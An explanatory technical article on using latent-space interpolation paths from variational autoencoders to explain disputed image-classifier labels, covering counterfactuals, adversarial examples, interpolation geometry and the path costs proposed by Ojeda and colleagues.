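# Latent-space paths between classes as explanations of disputed classifier labels

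## What could a series of examples say about a disputed label?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits has ten classes, 0 to 9. Suppose it labels a digit as a 2, but the person who wrote the digit says it is a 7. One way to explain the label is to show a row of pictures that starts with a plain 2, passes through the writer's digit and ends with a plain 7, with the classifier's score under each picture. A neural network generates most of these pictures by moving in small steps between the real ones, along a curve called a latent path.

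In this case the writer's picture is the *disputed input*, 2 is its *assigned class* and 7 is the *claimed class*. The classifier computes a *classifier score* for every class, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of that class given the picture, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A digit that scores 0.55 for 2 and 0.40 for 7 is labelled 2, and so is a digit that scores 0.99 for 2, so the label doesn't show how close the scores were. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the highest-scoring class changes. A picture in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The boundary is a surface in that space and can't be seen directly.

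A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input that the classifier would label differently, offered to explain the original label. Here it would be the writer's digit, redrawn just enough for the classifier to label it a 7. An *autoencoder*, which is a pair of networks, can do the redrawing. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training pushes the rebuilt picture close to the original, as *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) describes. The *latent space* is the space of all such codes. The decoder can also take a code that belongs to no real picture and, if training went well, will produce something that looks like a digit.

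### The plaintiff scenario

Ojeda, Sánchez and colleagues (2020), in *Auto Encoding Explanatory Examples with Stochastic Paths*, treat a disputed label as a court case, which they call the "litigation case". A classifier has put an input into one class, and a plaintiff complains that it belongs in another. The 2 that should have been a 7 is their example. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so it only needs to submit inputs and read the scores, without looking inside the network. The scenario also includes two *representative examples*, which are real pictures, one from each class, that the classifier labels correctly.

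Ojeda and colleagues propose explaining a disputed label with an ordered series of examples that runs from a representative of one class, through the disputed input, to a representative of the other. The decoder draws each example from a code. Their notation is inconsistent about whether the claimed class comes first or last, but the idea is the same either way. If the series runs from the assigned class to the claimed class, it starts at a clear 2, and the score for 7 should rise along it.

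Ojeda and colleagues define an explanation as text or pictures that give people a qualitative understanding of how the data relate to the classifier's output. They want it to show what the main factors in the decision were and whether changing one would have changed the decision. They treat the numbers in the code as these factors. An autoencoder learns its codes in order to rebuild pictures, which doesn't guarantee that a number in the code will match "length of the bottom stroke" or anything else the classifier responds to, so they also train the autoencoder using the classifier's scores. The row of pictures also depends on which representatives someone chooses. For example, a 7 with a crossbar will give a different row from a 7 without one.

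### From the nearest counterfactual to the adversarial example

The series extends an older and simpler kind of explanation, a single changed input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change next time. The person who wrote the 7 mostly wants to contest the decision.

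In general form, the statement is that the classifier returned one score because the input had certain values, and would have returned another score if some of those values had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Many changes would do, and Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest. They find it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

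For the disputed digit, $x$ is the writer's picture, $x'$ is a candidate replacement, $f(x')$ is the candidate's score for 7, and $y'$ is the target score. The first term penalizes missing that target. The second, $d$, measures the candidate's distance from the original. In practice, the search finds the best $x'$ for a fixed weight $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ to increase the penalty for missing the target, and repeats until the score is close enough. The result is roughly the nearest input that the classifier calls a 7.

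Even with three variables, this search can return impossible inputs. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, with race coded as 0 or 1. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search with race set to 0, then to 1, and keeping the closer solution. No similar fix exists for pixels, because nobody can write down which combinations of 784 grey values make a digit.

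Researchers had already run almost the same search on images for a different purpose. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give it a chosen label. They minimised the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the label, which is the objective above written slightly differently. For every network and picture they tried, they found a changed picture that people could hardly tell from the original and that the classifier got wrong. They called these pictures *adversarial examples*. More broadly, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed imperceptibly, or in a way that has no meaning for people, so that the classifier changes its label.

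The changes are tiny. Szegedy and colleagues made one small digit classifier misread every digit in its training set with an average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. Random noise nearly twice as large gave an error rate of 0%.

Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights of equal size $w$, some positive and some negative. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score adds 784 × 0.05 × $w$, or about 39$w$. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, so they typically shift the score by only about 1.4$w$. (This ignores that a pixel already at the end of its range can only move one way.) Real networks aren't weighted sums, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that they are close enough to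 linear for this to be the main cause.

Others disagree about the cause. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reviews the rival accounts and gives a geometric reason why a search for the *nearest* input goes wrong on images in particular. Real pictures fill a tiny part of pixel space, and those of different classes lie far apart, but the classifier still gives every point in between one of a few labels. So the closest input with another label is probably in a region where the classifier has had no training and its labels are unreliable. Newer networks seem to have the same problem, judging by the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

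The writer of the 7 would learn nothing from such a picture, because it would look exactly like the disputed digit with a different label attached. Yet it satisfies the objective, and Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". They attribute the difference to poorly chosen distances and to pictures that fall slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. A search limited to altering one pixel makes a minimal change, but it still fools classifiers without explaining anything. Adversarial pictures also keep working after someone prints and photographs them, so they can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift argue that these pictures lack meaning, since people can't reason about the grey value of pixel 412 as an applicant can reason about income.

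Freiesleben instead argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that never erred would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn as a 9, but no adversarial examples. This works well as a definition but gives little help in a dispute. If the writer is right that the digit is a 7, faint noise that flips the label to 7 produces a *correctly* classified picture, which isn't adversarial by Freiesleben's criterion but is still useless as an explanation. For disputed labels, the definition that matters is the broader one, which appeals to what people can perceive and make sense of.

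Researchers responded by searching over latent codes instead of inputs. *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (2023) cites the resemblance between unconstrained counterfactuals and adversarial examples as one reason for this change. *Latent-CF* (2020) uses a simple version of the method, which starts from the original input's code and follows the slope of the classifier's score through latent space until the score for the desired class is high enough. Every candidate passes through the decoder, which was trained to produce digits and not carefully arranged noise.

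This helps only as far as the decoder is good. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, say that their steps stay among natural images if the latent space represents such images well. They also show faces that it represents poorly, where the rebuilt versions have altered eyes, hair or profiles before any search begins. The decoder may also hide part of what the classifier responds to. One of the accounts that Freiesleben reviews holds that adversarial noise consists of patterns that predict the class, though people don't use them. If that is right, a decoder that can't draw such patterns will leave them out of the examples.

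### What the whole path adds

A single counterfactual gives the writer two pictures, before and after. If the top stroke has straightened and the bottom stroke has shrunk, the writer can't tell which change moved the score. A path adds intermediate pictures that show the order of the changes. Goldwasser and Hooker ran their search on a 6 that a small network had read as a 0. In the intermediate pictures, the stroke at the top left grew longer, and the score for 6 rose with each step. They did the same for a 7 that the network had read as a 1, and attributed the error to the tip of the 7 dipping down. That explanation is their interpretation of the pictures rather than a measurement. A path also can't separate the effects of two features that change together at every step.

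The path also shows where the label changes. Two writers might each say they wrote a 7 and dispute the same wrong label, with the same representatives at the ends of both paths. The classifier gives the first digit a score of 0.45 for 7 and labels the next picture in the row a 7. It gives the second digit a score of 0.03, and the label doesn't change until the picture is almost identical to the representative 7. The first digit is therefore close to the boundary and the second is far from it, at least along these paths.

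A series can also include examples on both sides of the disputed input. A search like Goldwasser and Hooker's starts from that input and moves in one direction. The series in the plaintiff scenario also extends back to a plain 2, so the writer can see what the disputed digit has in common with pictures that the classifier confidently labels as a 2. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* does something similar without a single ordered path. It shows users how some examples can change while staying in their class and how others "morph" into a different class.

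The *saliency map*, a more familiar way to explain image classifications, marks the pixels that most influence the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented one that highlights the areas of a picture that count for or against a given class. The original version plots how steeply the score changes as each pixel changes. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues call this slope a sort of instantaneous counterfactual, since it concerns only the first infinitesimal step away from the picture. For the writer's digit, a map might highlight the bottom stroke, but it wouldn't show whether that stroke should be shorter, straighter or gone, or how much change it would take to reach a 7. Ojeda and colleagues make a harsher criticism, based on earlier tests by other researchers, that some saliency maps come out the same regardless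 of the model they are supposed to explain.

None of this establishes who is right about the digit. Ojeda and colleagues present their series as an explanation of why the input "was misclassified", so they take it as given that the plaintiff is right about the label. In other disputes, the classifier may be wrong, the reference label (the one people recorded as correct and use to judge the classifier) may be wrong, or the input may be ambiguous, so that careful readers would disagree about it. Freiesleben allows for this last case in his definitions, under which some inputs have no true label because the experts who would supply one disagree.

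## How does an autoencoder turn two images into a path?

Most latent paths come from a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An ordinary encoder gives each picture one code. A VAE's encoder returns a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and training draws a new code from that distribution each time it uses the picture. In theory, the decoder is random too, because it assigns a probability to every possible picture for a given code.

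### What training does to the space between codes

Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Ojeda and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]+D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x),\,p(z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $z$ is a code, $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's cloud for that picture, and $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the picture given the code. The *prior*, $p(z)$, is a distribution of codes that the designer fixes in advance, usually a standard Gaussian, in which every number in the code follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

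The term with the logarithm is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the original picture a low probability. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud is from the prior and is zero when the two are identical. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) recounts that Kingma and Welling call this term's effect regularisation.

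The two terms conflict. With a code that is a single number, training for reconstruction alone could give a 2 a narrow cloud around −3 and a 7 a narrow cloud around 3, because codes that far apart are easy to distinguish. The decoder would get no training on codes near 0, so its output there could be anything. A Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ has a divergence of ½($\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2$). With a spread of 0.1, each of these two clouds has a divergence of 6.3. Clouds at −0.5 and 0.5 with a spread of 0.6 have a divergence of only 0.3 each. They overlap, so codes near 0 come sometimes from the 2 and sometimes from the 7, and the decoder learns to draw a compromise. If training reduced the divergence to zero, every picture would have the same cloud and the code would carry no information.

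The divergence term isn't always necessary. In *From Points to Spheres* (2025), a plain autoencoder with codes of 128 numbers produced smooth transitions from a 7 to an 8 and from a 3 to an 8. The gaps remained, though, and large shifts to a code degraded the pictures, sometimes to solid black.

Neither term involves a classifier or a label, so any match between the arrangement of the codes and the classifier's decisions is a by-product.

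### From two codes to a row of pictures

Suppose the row is to run from the writer's disputed digit to a representative 7. A program builds it in four steps.

1. It encodes both pictures and draws one code from each cloud, $z_0$ for the disputed digit and $z_T$ for the 7.
2. It computes evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, $z(t)=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z_T$, with $t$ going from 0 to 1. This is *linear interpolation*. (Ojeda and colleagues print the two weights the other way round, which gives the same line backwards.)
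3. It decodes each point into a picture.
4. It submits each picture to the classifier and records the score.

If the disputed digit has the code (1.2, −0.4) and the 7 has the code (−0.8, 1.0), the point a quarter of the way from the disputed digit to the 7 is (0.7, −0.05) and the midpoint is (0.2, 0.3). Each number in the code changes at a constant rate along the path, but the pixels don't, because the decoder isn't linear. This nonlinearity is why the path uses codes instead of pixels. Averaging the pixels of a 2 and a 7 gives an image with both digits faintly visible, while decoding the average of their codes should give a single digit with some features of each.

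The full series in the plaintiff scenario needs two such lines, one from the representative 2 to the disputed digit and another from there to the 7. The features that change may differ between the two lines, because they usually meet at an angle at the disputed digit's code. The picture there is a reconstruction, which can differ from what the writer wrote.

### Many paths from the same two pictures

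Running the program again gives a different row, since the encoder's clouds yield new codes and the decoder can draw a new picture from each point. What two pictures determine is therefore a distribution over paths. Ojeda and colleagues call it a path measure. In slightly tidied notation, the probability density of getting the pictures $\tilde{x}_0,\dots,\tilde{x}_n$ at the times $t_0,\dots,t_n$ is

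$$\int\!\!\int\Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{n}p_\theta\bigl(\tilde{x}_i\mid z(t_i)\bigr)\Bigr)\,q_\phi(z_0\mid x_0)\,q_\phi(z_T\mid x_T)\,dz_0\,dz_T$$

where $x_0$ and $x_T$ are the real pictures at the two ends, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the decoder and the encoder. The factor $q_\phi(z_0\mid x_0)$ gives the probability density of drawing this particular code for the starting picture, and $q_\phi(z_T\mid x_T)$ does the same for the final one. Together the two codes fix the line. Each factor $p_\theta$ is then the probability of drawing the picture $\tilde{x}_i$ from the point that the line has reached at time $t_i$. These factors multiply because, once the line is fixed, the decoder draws each picture independently of the rest. The integrals add up the result over every possible pair of codes.

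The formula works for any list of times. Removing one time from the list leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged, because the decoder's probabilities at the removed time sum to 1. Ojeda and colleagues can therefore treat the probabilities for all these lists as belonging to one random process in continuous time, the "stochastic path" of their title.

The two sources of randomness affect the pictures differently. A new pair of codes moves the whole line, which might give every picture in the row a slightly wider stroke. The decoder's own randomness adds grain that changes from one picture to the next, and programs commonly avoid it by showing the decoder's average picture instead of a random draw. The writer of the 7 should know that each row is one sample. If the halfway picture scores 0.3 for 7 in one row and 0.6 in another, neither number alone describes how the classifier behaves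 between the two digits. When Ojeda and colleagues need a single value, they sample several paths and average over them.

### Where the straight line goes wrong

The divergence term fills the region of latent space where codes from the prior fall. In a high-dimensional space, a straight line between two codes tends to leave that region. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the example of a 100-dimensional space with a standard Gaussian prior.

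The squared length of a code is the sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 100 and the length is about 10. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, so nearly all codes lie in a thin shell around the origin. The Gaussian density peaks at the origin, but there is so little space nearby that almost no draws land there. At the midpoint of two independent codes, each number is the average of two draws and has half the variance, so the squared length is about 50 and the length is about 7.1, more than four standard deviations below the average. A quarter of the way along the path, the length has already fallen to about 7.9. The decoder had almost no training on codes this short.

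Two random codes in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, but the dip is smaller for codes that point in similar directions. At 60 degrees, the midpoint has a length of 8.7. A disputed digit that looks a bit like a 2 and a bit like a 7 probably has a code fairly close to both, so the two short lines through it should be safer than one long line from a plain 2 to a plain 7.

Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, worked out how the mismatch grows. They compared the squared lengths that the generator meets in training with those it meets at midpoints, and found a divergence between the two distributions of

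$$\frac{d}{2}\,(1-\ln 2)$$

for codes of $d$ numbers. That is about 0.3 for two numbers and about 15 for a hundred. Shorter codes would avoid the problem, but a generator needs enough of them to capture how real pictures vary.

Kilcher and colleagues ran their experiments on generative adversarial networks, not autoencoders. In these networks, a generator trains against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The team chose pairs of codes equally far from the origin, on opposite sides. This is the hardest case because the line between the codes runs straight through the centre. With a Gaussian prior, the faces in the middle were what they call "garbage", and the discriminator's output dropped sharply there. Generators with short codes still produced satisfactory pictures, but quality fell quickly as the codes got longer.

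### Arcs, new priors and rescaling

White's remedy was *spherical interpolation*, which follows an arc around the origin instead of cutting across:

$$z(t)=\frac{\sin\bigl((1-t)\,\omega\bigr)}{\sin\omega}\,z_0+\frac{\sin(t\,\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,z_T$$

where $\omega$ is the angle between the two codes. For codes at right angles, the weights at the midpoint are 0.71 and 0.71 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, which brings the length back to 10. The match with the prior is only approximate, but *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that it becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.

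Kilcher and colleagues found that pictures along an arc were realistic and the discriminator's output stayed level, but many of the pictures had little to do with either end. An arc is also longer than a straight line, and when the two codes are on nearly opposite sides of the origin, a tiny change in one can send the arc round another way. In a dispute, unrelated pictures could be worse than blurry ones. If the arc from a 2 to a 7 passes through something like a 3, the row will look convincing even though the classifier's score is responding partly to a different digit.

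Kilcher and colleagues preferred to keep the straight line and change the prior. They drew the squared length of each code from a gamma distribution that puts far more codes near the origin, so that the decoder is trained there. The divergence at the midpoint then stays constant, however many dimensions the codes have. Straight lines gave smooth transitions in their tests, though the midpoints tended towards a generic face looking straight ahead, with few unusual features. Some mismatch remains. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) explains that no straight-line scheme can preserve the commonly used code distributions, because they have a finite mean. The prior would need tails so heavy that it has no mean, like those of the Cauchy distribution. Struski, Sadowski and colleagues (2019) point out in *Feature-Based Interpolation and Geodesics in the Latent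 Spaces of Generative Models* that straight lines also rely on the prior having a single peak, and they search for curved routes instead.

The simplest repair is to rescale each point on the line by dividing it by $\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}$, which restores the right spread at every step. *Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework* (2021) gives this formula. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) extended it to mixtures of any number of codes in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* and tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model that makes a picture by removing noise in many steps. Its code is the noise it starts from. They took 1,250 pairs of photographs, ran the model backwards to find each photograph's noise, interpolated, and counted how often a classifier gave the in-between pictures the correct class. The rate was 3.92% for straight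 lines, 64.6% for arcs and 67.4% for rescaled lines. The straight line's failure is expected from the arithmetic, because the codes have tens of thousands of numbers. However, both photographs in each pair showed the same class, so the test did not measure interpolation between classes.

Even a code of the right length can produce a poor picture. Bodin and colleagues gave the model a code of the most likely length in which every number was the same, and it didn't produce a proper picture. They also found codes that accurately rebuilt the photographs they came from but were statistically unlike the noise the model had trained on. Interpolating between such codes often gave poor pictures. White had warned of a similar problem in VAEs, where "dead zones" are covered by the prior but not by the training data.

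### What newer autoencoders have changed

The early results concern small models with one code per picture. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) splits the code into a compact part for what the picture shows and a noise part for the remaining detail. It then connects two pictures with a straight line between their compact parts and an arc between their noise parts. On faces, the pose, background and features changed gradually, whereas an earlier diffusion model without the compact part gave uneven transitions. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) places all codes on a sphere, so an arc between two codes stays on it, and shows one smooth transition between the depth maps of two unrelated scenes.

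Straight lines also work well when the two images are alike. *MRExtrap* (2025) interpolated between brain scans of the same person taken about two to four years apart, and the volumes of the brain regions changed at a roughly steady rate. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) found straight lines reliable only when both images had the same structure and spatial layout. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, which makes them easier to interpolate between than most photographs.

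Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the VAEs behind common image generators heavily mix the codes of different classes. In *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder*, they built an autoencoder on features from DINOv3, an existing vision network that keeps classes apart, and added a small second encoder for colour and fine detail. They aimed to train generators faster, but the change could also improve or worsen paths between classes. A line from one class to another is less likely to pass through a third, but wider gaps between classes may also mean more codes on which the decoder was not trained.

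Modern generators can still change abruptly partway along a path. *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (2025) moved in small, even steps between two codes of a face generator that used flow matching, a method related to diffusion. The face barely changed over part of the path, then jumped to a different one that closely resembled a training picture. A classifier's score would jump at the same place, and a reader could mistake the generator's jump for the classifier's decision boundary.

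The most careful measurements of this kind are on text. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) compared four text autoencoders on 100 pairs of texts, decoding 101 points on the line between each pair and measuring how improbable the decoded text was under a separate language model. All four accurately reproduced the real texts at the ends and differed only in the middle. Training the encoder jointly with the diffusion model cut the worst value to about a third of that of an otherwise identical version. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) reports that midpoints often decode into locally coherent phrases, but that straight lines don't reliably keep the meaning. Newer autoencoders decode the middle of the line better but still not reliably, and accurate endpoints are poor evidence of how well the middle decodes.

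### How the score moves along the line

Even if every picture in the row looks right, the classifier's score may not rise evenly along it. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, drew straight latent lines between MNIST digits of different classes and plotted the score for the second digit's class along them. They used 50 classifiers trained on images, which scored the decoded pictures, and 50 trained on the VAE's codes, which scored the points on the line directly. Their codes have 16 numbers, so the line's midpoint is only about 1.7 standard deviations too close to the origin, and this dip matters much less than in White's example.

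The image-trained classifiers' scores stayed near 0, rose sharply, and then stayed near 1, though in one case the curve had several peaks along the way. The code-trained classifiers' scores rose smoothly without falling, but the curves varied noticeably between classifiers.

Theobald and colleagues attribute the steepness to the emptiness of pixel space that Freiesleben described. A classifier can place its boundary anywhere in the gap between two classes without misclassifying any training digits, and ordinary training tends to produce a sharp rise there. The VAE uses most of its latent space for realistic digits and compresses the unrealistic ones between classes into thin layers, which makes the rise look even steeper. To check this, they turned a 5 into a 1 both by blending pixels and by moving through latent space. The same image-trained classifiers switched over a shorter stretch of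 the latent line than of the pixel blend.

Both groups of classifiers had the same lines, so the lines alone can't explain the shape of the curves. But the code-trained classifiers differ from the others in several ways, any of which could contribute to the smoothness. They skip the decoder, work with 16 numbers instead of 784, and learn only their last few layers for the task. They are also less accurate, at about 96% on test digits against 99%.

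If the classifier that labelled the 7 had learned from images, the smooth curve would be the wrong one to show the person who wrote the digit, because it would describe a different classifier. Theobald and colleagues accept this limit, since their method supplies its own classifiers and can't inspect someone else's.

Because of the compression, equal steps in latent space can produce very unequal changes in the picture, so a label that changes late on the line doesn't reliably mean that the disputed digit is far from the boundary. If the rise is steep, all of it may fall between two neighbouring pictures in a row of ten or so evenly spaced ones. The program then has to add more points there so that the writer can see which change in the digit went with the change of label.

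## How is the classifier's behaviour written into the path?

A plain autoencoder is trained without the classifier, so nothing controls how straight lines in its latent space cross the decision boundary. One way to get a particular kind of crossing is to bend the path through latent space and leave the autoencoder unchanged. Ojeda and colleagues instead keep the line between two codes straight and train the autoencoder until that line decodes into the kind of series they want.

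Suppose the line from the writer's disputed digit to a representative 7 decodes into ten pictures whose scores for 7 rise in even steps. After retraining that leaves the classifier unchanged, the same ten evenly spaced points might decode into different pictures, five scoring near 0 and five near 1. The fullest account of the method is in the first author's dissertation, *Approximate Inference Applications to Representation Learning and Stochastic Processes Problems* (Ojeda Marin, 2021).

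### A cost for each picture and a total for the path

The idea comes from mechanics. Physicists can find the path of a thrown ball by giving every conceivable path a number, called the action, and picking out the path for which the action is (usually) lowest. The action is the integral over time of another quantity, the Lagrangian, which depends on where the ball is at each moment and how fast it is moving. Ojeda and colleagues define a *semantic Lagrangian*, $L$, which is a cost for the picture at each point of a path. The action is again the integral:

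$$S[x]=\int_0^1 L\bigl(x(t),x_0,x_T\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $x(t)$ is the decoded picture at time $t$, and $x_0$ and $x_T$ are the real pictures at the two ends. The published notation is inconsistent about direction, so we run time from 0 to 1 and every path from the assigned class to the claimed class. The classifier's scores for those two classes are $f_a(x)$ and $f_c(x)$.

Physics determines the ball's Lagrangian, but someone has to choose the Lagrangian for a path through latent space. Ojeda Marin describes this choice as putting an objective value on "a certain subjective notion of explanations".

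Training then minimises a total loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[S[x]\bigr]$$

The first part is the usual VAE loss. The second is the action, averaged over the random paths that the encoder and decoder produce and weighted by $\lambda$. The full method also penalises scores that fall when they should rise (the monotonicity penalty) and paths whose ends drift away from the real pictures (the endpoint penalty).

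Nobody can compute the average over all paths exactly, so the program estimates it from $K$ sampled paths with $n$ pictures each:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[S[x]\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L\bigl(x^{k}(t_j),x_0,x_T\bigr)$$

In each round of training, the program computes the VAE loss on a batch of ordinary training digits. It then draws codes for the pictures in the dispute, picks random times between 0 and 1, sorts them, and decodes the points on the line at those times. The classifier scores the decoded pictures, and the program averages their costs and adjusts the encoder and decoder weights to lower the VAE loss and this average together. If the costs average −0.81 on one sampled path and −0.34 on another, the estimated action is their mean, −0.575. Because the times change each round, the autoencoder can't learn to do well at ten fixed positions and badly in between.

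Ojeda Marin's settings vary a lot. For a simple MNIST network, he samples 100 paths of 20 pictures in each round and gives the action a weight of 0.001. For a convolutional MNIST network, he uses 5 paths of 20 pictures and a weight of 1,000, and for photographs of celebrities' faces, 10 paths of 10 pictures and a weight of 0.5. These weights aren't directly comparable, since the size of the VAE loss depends on details such as whether the program sums or averages the error over pixels. But their millionfold range suggests that there is no standard for how strongly the classifier should shape the pictures.

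The VAE loss covers the whole dataset, but the action covers only the pictures in the dispute, so as Ojeda Marin writes the algorithm, every dispute needs its own training run. If two people dispute the labels of two different 7s, their rows come from different autoencoders, and differences between the rows may be due to the autoencoders as well as the digits.

### The minimum hesitant path

The main cost in the experiments depends on how far apart the two scores are:

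$$L_1=-\bigl(f_c(x(t))-f_a(x(t))\bigr)^2$$

It is −1 when the classifier is certain of either class and 0 when the two scores are equal. Minimising it favours paths that stay mostly among pictures the classifier labels confidently and pass quickly through doubtful ones. Ojeda Marin wants this so that the row shows clearly which pictures fall on which side.

With only two classes, the assigned-class score is one minus the claimed-class score, so a claimed-class score of 0.05 costs −(0.05 − 0.95)², or −0.81. A score of 0.95 costs the same. Here is the average for several possible rows:

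| Claimed-class scores along the path | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.81 |
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.81 |
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | −0.81 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.81 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | −0.5 |

The gradual row does worst, even though it starts and ends with complete certainty. Those two ends weigh heavily in an average of only five pictures. Over many evenly spaced pictures, the average for a steady rise approaches −0.33. The cost therefore favours an abrupt change.

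This cost doesn't distinguish between the other four rows. Ojeda Marin's example of a good path is one on which the decision changes only once and as fast as possible. The cost accounts for the speed of the change but not the number of changes, so a row that flips to 7, back to 2 and then to 7 again gets the same value as a row that flips once. The monotonicity penalty has to rule that out. A row that never reaches the claimed class also gets the same value, so something else has to ensure that the path ends at a real 7.

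The penalty is also the same wherever the label changes, whether after the first picture or after the third. The rest of the loss therefore determines where the change happens, and it mostly measures how well the digits are drawn. Training this way makes a late change of label even weaker evidence that the disputed digit lies far from the boundary.

Because a digit classifier has ten classes, training also discourages detours through a third digit, which were a problem for arcs through latent space. If a picture in the middle of the row is clearly a 3, the scores for 2 and 7 are both near 0, and the cost is also near 0, its worst possible value.

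### The minimum transformation path

This cost uses the slope of the claimed-class score:

$$L_2=\bigl\lVert\nabla f_c(x(t))-\alpha\,\dot x(t)\bigr\rVert^2$$

For an MNIST picture, $\nabla f_c$ contains the slopes that the original saliency map plots, one for each of the 784 pixels. $\dot x$ contains the rates at which the pixels change along the path, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The penalty is zero when the picture changes in the direction that raises the score fastest, at a speed proportional to the slope. This is meant to keep irrelevant changes out of the row. For example, if the strokes get thicker along the path without affecting the score, the thickening adds to the penalty.

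Multiplying out the square shows more about what the action rewards:

$$\int_0^1 L_2\,dt=\int_0^1\lVert\nabla f_c\rVert^2\,dt+\alpha^2\!\int_0^1\lVert\dot x\rVert^2\,dt-2\alpha\bigl[f_c(x(1))-f_c(x(0))\bigr]$$

The last term comes from the product of slope and velocity. That product is just the rate at which the score changes, so its integral is the total rise in the score from one end to the other. If both end pictures are fixed, every path between them has the same total rise. What separates a good path from a bad one is then how long it spends where the score is steep, and how much the pixels move. The cheapest path lingers where the score is nearly flat and crosses the steep part fairly quickly, though not in a single leap, because fast movement is expensive too. (Reversing the direction of the path only changes the sign of the last term, so the confusion over direction doesn't affect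 which route between fixed ends is best.)

A path that followed the slope from the writer's digit would probably not arrive at the chosen 7, so in practice the cost won't reach zero. The velocity $\dot x$ is also a problem because the decoder's pictures are random. If a pixel has a 50% chance of being white, pictures drawn from two neighbouring points will differ at that pixel half the time, however close the points are. Dividing that difference by smaller and smaller time steps makes the "velocity" grow without limit. Ojeda Marin recognises the general difficulty and suggests smoothing the path or using a decoder with negligible randomness.

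### The fixed-length path

The remaining cost is the speed at which the picture changes:

$$L_3=\lVert\dot x(t)\rVert_g,\qquad g=J^{\top}J$$

$J$ is a table of how strongly each pixel responds to each number in the code. The matrix $g$ converts movement in latent space into distance in pixel space, so a code moving with velocity $\dot z$ changes the picture at speed $\sqrt{\dot z^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\dot z}$. If two equal steps in latent space change the picture by 1 and 5 units, they contribute 1 and 5 to the action, and the total is the path's length in pixel space. For a random decoder, $g$ also includes a second matrix of the same form, which describes how the decoder's spread changes with the code.

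Ojeda and colleagues call the result a fixed-length path, but minimising the cost shortens the path rather than fixing its length. The dissertation's name, "minimum deformation path", is better because the aim is a row without unnecessary changes. The formula doesn't include the classifier, so using this cost alone would produce the same row for any classifier.

Penalising length also doesn't spread the changes evenly across the steps. A row that changes by 1 unit at each of six steps has a length of 6, and so does a row that stays still for five steps and then changes by 6 units. The path can therefore still contain the sudden jumps that make it hard to see which feature mattered.

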